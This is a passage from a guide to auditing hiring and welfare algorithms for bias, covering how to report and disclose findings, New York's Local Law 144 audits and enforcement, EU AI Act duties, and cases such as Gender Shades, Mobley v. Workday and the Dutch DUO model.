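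The auditors could not determine what caused the disparities. The records contain no qualifications or work experience, and 24% don't list a gender. TalentClue's vendor did not tell Barcelona Activa or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or whether anyone had tested it for bias. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did.

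An auditor with a test account could have run the same search on pairs of invented profiles that differed only in sex. This would have tested the platform without revealing its code. But Barcelona Activa kept no record of the search terms its analysts used, the candidates the searches left out, or the analysts' reasons for rejecting others, so the auditor would have had to guess the search terms. To separate the platform's effect from the analysts', the service would need to log all three, and its contract with the vendor would need to include the right to test the platform.

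## Writing up findings and disclosing them

The auditors in Barcelona could not tell whether the commercial platform or the city's own analysts had caused the gaps in shortlisting. A reader who saw only the shortlisting rates would not know this, so investigators have to describe what they could not determine as carefully as what they found.

### What a report should contain

The table lists what other people need in order to judge an audit, with examples from an imagined test of the hospital's language model.

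| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and dates | Version of 1 October 2026, tested on 2–4 November |
| Access given and refused | The vendor gave black-box access and the hospital's instructions; the hospital refused to share past applications |
| Funding and veto rights | A university grant; the vendor could read the draft for 30 days but not block it |
| Source of the data | 1,000 invented applications based on real CVs |
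| Groups and measures, with reasons | Women and men, compared by invitation rate, because the model decides whom to invite |
| Sample size and uncertainty | 1,000 pairs; a gap of 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 7.4 |
| Tests that found nothing | No clear gap between white and Black names (0.4 points, interval −1.8 to 2.6) |
| Limits | No real applicants, and no test of what recruiters do with the answers |

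Investigators are most tempted to leave out the tests that found nothing. An investigator who makes 20 comparisons and reports only the significant one may be presenting a chance result as evidence of bias. She can guard against this by writing a dated plan of her comparisons before she runs them and publishing it with the results. She should also publish the counts behind each rate so that readers can calculate other measures.

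### Model cards and audit cards

A model card is a short standard document that describes a model, including its intended uses and known limits. The developer usually writes it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar document for an audit. It covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access, time and money they had, how the client chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits.

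The auditors should also state on the card what would make their results out of date, such as substantial retraining or a new use for the model. For the hospital, a change to its instructions would be enough.

Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, but only seven specified their access and resources. Three gave details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison. None specified when its results would expire. Many of the reports were developers' accounts of their own models, so independent bias audits may disclose more. Only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that the researchers examined asked for access and resources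 to be reported.

An audit card leaves the details of the method to guidance on each kind of test, so an investigator auditing for bias still has to add the groups, measures and counts. Readers also can't easily verify her statements about her own independence, and filling in the card takes time that a small team may not have.

The report should also name the standard the auditor applied. The German Marshall Fund warns about privacy assessments that measure a company only against its own goals. Google once submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services several times during the same period.

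### One finding for three readers

The experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers have little time and tend to read evaluation reports at a high level. An investigator may therefore need several versions of the same finding. A technical reader needs enough detail to check the calculation:

> The model screened 1,000 applications twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. It invited only the man in 100 pairs and only the woman in 50, and gave the same answer for both in the other 850. The invitation rate was 5.0 percentage points higher under men's names (95% interval 2.6 to 7.4).

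A regulator needs to know what the result suggests and what to ask for next:

> The hospital uses this model to choose applicants for interview. When only the name changed, the model selected 55% of applications under men's names and 50% under women's. This is evidence that it reacts to an applicant's apparent sex. The applicants were invented, so the test does not show how many real women lost interviews. Past applications and scores would help establish this, but the hospital has refused to share them.

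The public version can leave out the interval, but it shouldn't sound more certain than the others:

> A hospital uses AI to help choose whom to interview. In a test with invented applications, the AI invited 55 out of every 100 applicants when they had a man's name and 50 out of every 100 when they had a woman's. Most applications got the same result under either name. The test cannot show whether any particular woman missed an interview because of her name.

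### How a correct figure becomes a false claim

The model preferred the man in 100 pairs and the woman in 50, and the name made no difference in the other 850. A headline writer could turn this result into "AI twice as likely to prefer men", which leaves out the 850 pairs.

Calling a disparity unlawful is a more serious mistake. An investigator can report the hospital's impact ratio of 0.6 from the earlier example and say that it justifies a closer look. If she writes that the hospital broke the law, she claims to know that the hospital has no adequate justification for the disparity, such as a genuine need for experience that more of the men had. The paired test is stronger evidence of unequal treatment because the applications differed only in the names, but a court would still have to decide whether the model's reaction to names affected a real applicant and who was responsible.

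Lighthouse Reports wrote in its summary of the Rotterdam investigation that the system "discriminates based on ethnicity, age, gender, and parenthood". The evidence for those four characteristics varies widely. Age and sex had clear effects on their own, parenthood had only a small one, and the finding on ethnicity rests on the higher scores for people with poor Dutch. "The model gave higher risk scores to women, young people and people with poor Dutch" would be harder to dispute.

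Investigators can also understate a finding. In the smaller version of the hospital test, with 200 applications, the interval ran from −0.3 to 10.3 points. Reporting "We found no evidence of bias" would be technically defensible, but the vendor could use that sentence in an advertisement. It would be more useful to report "We could not rule out a gap of 10 points."

### The order of disclosure

An investigator should start by asking colleagues to look for errors in her findings. According to the Pulitzer Center, the Rotterdam team footnoted every claim and number with the result that supported it, and a data reporter at WIRED looked for weaknesses in the method.

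The team asked outside computer scientists, statisticians and human rights specialists to review its method both before and after it ran the experiment. The earlier review is worth the delay, because a reviewer who sees only finished results may find a fault when it is too late to collect better data.

The investigator then sends the method and results to both the developer and the deployer, since either the vendor's model or the hospital's instructions could have caused the gap, and sets a deadline for replying. Rotterdam had three weeks to reply. *Gender Shades* went to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, on 19 December 2017, in a version that named no company. The results and the companies' names became public 52 days later.

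A complaint to a regulator usually works best after the company has had a chance to respond, because the complaint can then include the company's reply and address its objections. If the investigator fears that the company will delete records, she should go to the regulator first and ask it to order the company to keep them. She can publish before the regulator decides. The published report should include the company's response, any repeat of the test, and an address for corrections.

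#### How much notice to give

Telling the company about the findings before publishing them lets it point out mistakes, such as a test of a version it no longer uses. The company may also fix the model sooner, and giving it a fair chance to reply can help the investigator if it later threatens to sue for defamation.

But advance notice also gives the company time to prepare its publicity, close the investigator's account or adjust the model to pass her particular test. Before she writes to the company, the investigator should save her evidence and set aside some test cases to keep secret. If the company announces a fix, she can run the secret cases and publish both sets of results.

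Software security researchers commonly give 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, cite researchers who waited that long before publishing an attack that made ChatGPT reveal training data. The delay makes sense because early publication could help others use the attack. Publishing a bias finding rarely helps anyone do harm, and each week it is withheld, a biased hiring model may lead to more applicants being denied an interview. For most bias audits, a few weeks' notice seems a better compromise than three months.

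### Proposals for coordinated disclosure

Even an investigator who wants to report a flaw may not know where to send the report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know some of these systems existed. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. The number of questions ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on a form from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government.

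Disclosure systems built for security flaws are poorly suited to bias. Cattell and colleagues explain that the usual definition of a software vulnerability requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A model that marks down women may cause no such harm.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form for reporting any kind of flaw, with six required questions. The investigator can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and databases at once. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the exact version of the model, how the investigator accessed it, and where she was, because a model may be offered through many products. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that forward reports by subject, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about Llama 3.3.

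These proposals help a report reach the right people but don't specify who decides whether it is correct. Under Cattell and colleagues' plan, the developer would first publish a model card that describes the model's intended uses and what it should not do. The investigator would then submit examples of inputs and outputs that contradict the card. If the developer rejected them, for instance as an unrepresentative sample, the investigator could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without releasing it. Once the developer or the panel accepted a flaw, automated tests would check whether it recurred in later versions.

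The panel would be useful for bias because both sides can mislead. An investigator can pick the 20 worst answers out of thousands, and a developer can dismiss a sound study by citing statistics nobody else can see. However, if a developer promises very little on its card, the panel has little to enforce. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" rule, which would add a use to the card once enough people had adopted it. A language model could then be judged on hiring even if its developer had never mentioned that use.

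### Did naming companies change their products?

The best-known test of whether public disclosure works involved face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that three companies' systems misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs. They added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not tested. The gap in the table is the difference in error rate between the groups for which each system did worst and best, in percentage points:

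| Company | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 |

All three companies named in *Gender Shades* released new versions of their systems within seven months. The new versions had error rates for darker-skinned women that were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it influenced them.

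The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had measured their systems in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Two companies are a very small comparison group, and Kairos had responded publicly to *Gender Shades* without being named in it. The named companies might already have planned some of their improvements. They also received private notice before the publicity, so the study can't show whether notice alone would have been enough.

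The choice of which answers to count also made a large difference. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its system gave with at least 99% confidence.

#### What the companies did not fix

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues reported another test, which they ran in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap between the best and worst groups in identifying sex was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 points for Amazon, which the 2019 follow-up had named. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no public audit had covered. But the gap in estimating age was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon.

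Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the task that auditors publicly test. No earlier audit had measured the gap in age estimates, so it is also possible that the companies tried to reduce it and failed. Either way, an investigator should be wary of narrow fixes. For example, the hospital's vendor could make its model ignore women's names but still penalize career breaks.

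An audit can also improve a system that perhaps should not exist. *Saving Face* points out that software that classifies people as men or women can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it meets its own standard of accuracy.

### Publishing code and data without exposing people

Other researchers can check an audit much more easily if they have its code and data. The Rotterdam team put its materials on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that readers could test their own ideas on the city's model. The team replaced the real records with synthetic ones.

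Releasing synthetic records is a reasonable way to let people run the code, but such records can hide a disparity, as the Oxford simulations showed. The investigator should therefore also publish the results from the real records and label each set of results clearly. Invented applications raise few privacy problems, but a developer could train its next model on them, which is another reason to withhold some.

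Totals can reveal individuals too. Suppose one table shows that 12 women over 50 applied and the model invited three, and another shows that 11 women over 50 without a career break applied and the model invited three. Anyone who knows the one woman with a career break can work out that the model rejected her. Leaving out small groups helps only if readers can't recover them by subtraction, so the investigator has to check all the tables together. She should also publish charts as plain images, because a chart's code can contain the records behind it, as Rotterdam's did.

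Photographs are harder to protect, because a face identifies a person without a name. *Gender Shades* used pictures of members of parliament and *Saving Face* used pictures of celebrities, whose faces were already public. Raji and colleagues warn that collecting more pictures of under-represented groups can put those people at risk. IBM's *Diversity in Faces*, a dataset meant to make face analysis fairer, used photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

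### Telling the people the model judged

An investigator seldom has the names and addresses of the people a model scored, but the deployer does. The investigator should ask the deployer to write to those people, and ask a regulator to require this if the deployer refuses.

The hospital in the earlier example can't determine which women were affected by bias, so it should write to all 210 it rejected. It could explain that it used a model, describe what the test found, and say that it doesn't know whether bias changed any particular woman's outcome. It should offer each woman her score and a fresh review by a person, and tell her where to complain and by what date.

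In the European Union, people can also ask for the personal data an organisation holds about them. The Rotterdam journalists encouraged welfare recipients to request their risk scores and the inputs behind them. These requests helped the reporters find out whether the model or something else had led to an investigation, a problem they faced in every interview. One man learned that his mental health struggles had contributed to his score.

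Many people in Rotterdam were afraid to talk because the city had stopped their benefits before. Reporters spent weeks attending informal mothers' groups to gain their trust. An investigator who wants to reach the people her figures describe may need similar help from community groups. She may also need translations, since many of the people Rotterdam's model penalised for poor Dutch would have struggled to read a notice in Dutch.

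## Audit reports required by law and what regulators do with them

When a law requires an audit, it makes many of the choices about what to measure and whom to tell that investigators make themselves when they audit a model on their own initiative. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York City as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year.

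### What the New York audit must contain

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises this measure because employers set their own thresholds. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The reported ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25, which the audit would miss.

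An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate. In the city's worked example, 17 of the 2,571 invented applicants are Native American women, and the tool selects seven of them. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the only one in the example below 0.8, and the auditor could omit it. With so few people, the low ratio could easily be due to chance, but the rule also means that the smallest groups may never get a ratio.

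Auditors normally use records of real applicants. They may pool records from several employers, even if the employers were hiring for different jobs, but pooling can hide bias in particular positions. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, auditors may use "test data" instead. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets no standard for test data or statistical significance, but it forbids auditors to estimate applicants' race or sex.

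An auditor is disqualified if she helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay her, and the city has no list of approved auditors.

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

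Local Law 144 does not require any particular audit result. In another of the city's invented examples, a "culture fit" tool gives above-median scores to 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would have to publish it, but the law would let it keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's own discrimination laws.

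### Few employers published an audit

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, for up to half an hour each. Wright and colleagues counted 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

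A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule conclusions reached in another way. If the hospital's recruiter gives the model's score the same weight as an applicant's references, the hospital doesn't need an audit. The hospital itself decides whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the score. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

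Employers also have a reason not to publish an unfavorable audit. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) sets a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation and counts each day of use as a separate violation, so using a tool all year without a valid audit could cost about $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring one. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

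The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Neither study could prove that employers were withholding the worst results.

### What 116 audits showed

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city keeps no public register. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

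About 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios in the earlier study, because a single audit can report more than 20 ratios and one low ratio is enough for it to be counted. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. The groups in these comparisons are smaller, so chance has more influence on the ratios.

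Many of the figures were hard to trust:

- In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. The city's definition makes this impossible, because it divides each group's rate by the highest one.
- In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% could have been.
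- About 16% of reports used test data. Some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats people.
- In 62% of audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job.

Pooling data across employers made it hard to connect a result to any one of them. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that appeared to include results from the same analyses. An applicant rejected by one of these companies couldn't tell from its audit how much of the data came from that company.

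Some employers and auditors also erased the previous year's audit when they posted the new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Despite these gaps, some companies made strong claims about their results. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The researchers recommend that employers file each audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator publish all the audits in one place. Employers could then no longer quietly replace old results, but they could still decide that the law didn't cover their tools.

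### How the city checked the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits.

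The department had found the 32 companies in lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists contained only companies that had published something, so checking those companies could not reveal an employer that used a tool but posted nothing.

The department relied on complaints to find such employers, and the complaints system hardly worked. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to report hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about a tool if they don't know an employer is using it. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period.

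A lack of expertise was another problem. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department she then headed was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the department had not consulted it when judging potential violations.

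The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more thoroughly, with technical help, and to ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, to find out why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

Sam Levine, who became commissioner in January 2026, has been much more active, though mainly on other subjects. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes actions in the first months of the year over delivery workers' pay, employment agencies' charges and hotel fees, but none under Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and it advises companies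 to list their automated hiring tools. The department is therefore better equipped to check audits than it was during the Comptroller's review, but that does not yet show that it is checking them.

*NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would create an AI oversight office inside the department to handle complaints and recommend enforcement. It would not require employers to file their audits.

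### What European regulators and the public will see

The EU AI Act gives regulators far more information than New York's law does, but it gives the public fewer figures. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the hospital's model, were due to apply from August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027.

| | New York City | EU, for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
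| Who tests for bias | An independent auditor, every year | The provider, which certifies its own compliance |
| What the regulator receives | Nothing automatically | An incident report if something serious goes wrong; documents and data on request |
| What the public sees | Selection rates and impact ratios | An entry in an EU database, including the instructions for use |
| What the applicant receives | Notice that the employer uses a tool | Notice, and an explanation on request |
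| What must follow from bias | Nothing under this law | The provider must take steps to prevent and reduce it |

The provider must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must keep the technical documentation, including test results, for ten years after putting the system on the market. Regulators, but not the public, can demand this material under the powers described earlier.

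The public database may still be useful to an outside investigator because it includes the instructions for use of hiring tools. The instructions must describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The words "where appropriate" leave the provider some discretion, so an investigator can't count on finding a table of impact ratios.

An investigator's findings may also force a provider to contact the regulator. The Act counts a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as a "serious incident" if an AI system directly or indirectly caused it. The provider must report the incident once it establishes that its system was the probable cause, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. An investigator who sends the hospital's vendor strong evidence of discrimination should therefore record the date.

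### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output and significantly affects someone, and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

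The laboratory technician would learn from a good answer that the hospital rejected everyone who scored below 70 and that her four years out of work had lowered her score by 12 points. She could take this to an equality body or a lawyer. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to other applicants' results, so she still wouldn't know how often the model rejected women. The hospital might also need the vendor's help to answer her.

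European data protection law already provides a similar right when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result, which is much like a paired test on one person's record. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

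### The federal retreat in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that impose disparate-impact liability. That September, the EEOC decided to close its disparate-impact investigations. An impact ratio of 0.6 by itself is now unlikely to lead to federal action. A paired test still could, because the order doesn't cover disparate treatment.

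This also weakens New York's law. Wright and colleagues explain that the law relied partly on the risk of EEOC enforcement to push employers towards fairer tools. Employers may now be less afraid to publish a poor result, but they may also have less reason to fix the tool.

The federal changes may also have created a technical problem for Local Law 144. The law requires auditors to compare the groups that employers must report on a federal form, and the EEOC abolished that reporting duty in December 2026. An employer might argue that auditors no longer have any groups they must compare. The city could reply that the law adopted the groups as they stood in 2021, but an amendment listing them would be safer.

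A rejected applicant can still sue under Title VII, but she must first file a charge with the EEOC. If the agency closes the charge without acting, it gives her a notice that allows her to sue. She then has to pay for the experts and data analysis that a federal investigation might have provided.

### States and private lawsuits

State law has become more important as federal enforcement has declined. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, that prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to notify people. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This data could matter more to an investigator than a published summary, because she needs it to reconstruct a decision.

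Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2025, legislators postponed its effective date from February 2026 to the end of June 2026, and efforts to replace it continued into 2026. A federal executive order calls for legislation to override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, but Congress had passed no such law when the law firm Goldberg Segalla reviewed the order.

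State officials can also use older laws. In July 2025, three months after the order on disparate impact, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. New York's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026).

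*Mobley v. Workday* is the private lawsuit with the widest potential reach. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling matters because New York's law places no duties on vendors. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

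Those rulings did not decide whether the software discriminates. Mobley's rejections alone can't show how the software treated other older applicants, or whether it or the employers rejected him. The claimants need scores and outcomes for many applicants, which only Workday and its customers hold.

### From an outside finding to a settlement

In one concluded American case, a job applicant did the first test. In 2020 she applied to teach English online for iTutorGroup, which rejected her. She applied again with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. She took the result to the EEOC.

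Her paired test was strong evidence about her own application, but it didn't show how many others the company had rejected in the same way. After investigating, the EEOC concluded that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, without admitting wrongdoing. Wright and colleagues point out that the software screened out everyone above a certain age, which made this different from a typical disparate-impact case. A bias that only lowered older applicants' scores would have been much harder to prove from two applications.

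The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a model to choose which students to check for grant fraud. Students living away from their parents got a larger grant, and the model assigned risk by type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. In June 2023 reporters revealed that nearly all the accused students whose lawyers they had contacted came from migrant families. The education minister suspended the model and ordered an investigation.

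Students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest, so the reporters' figures could not show how the model treated students in general. DUO couldn't tell from its own records either, because they did not include students' origins. The national statistics office had that information and supplied totals by origin for several hundred thousand students, without identifying anyone. These totals confirmed that the model had selected students with a migrant background more often. The government apologised in March 2024, and that November it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.
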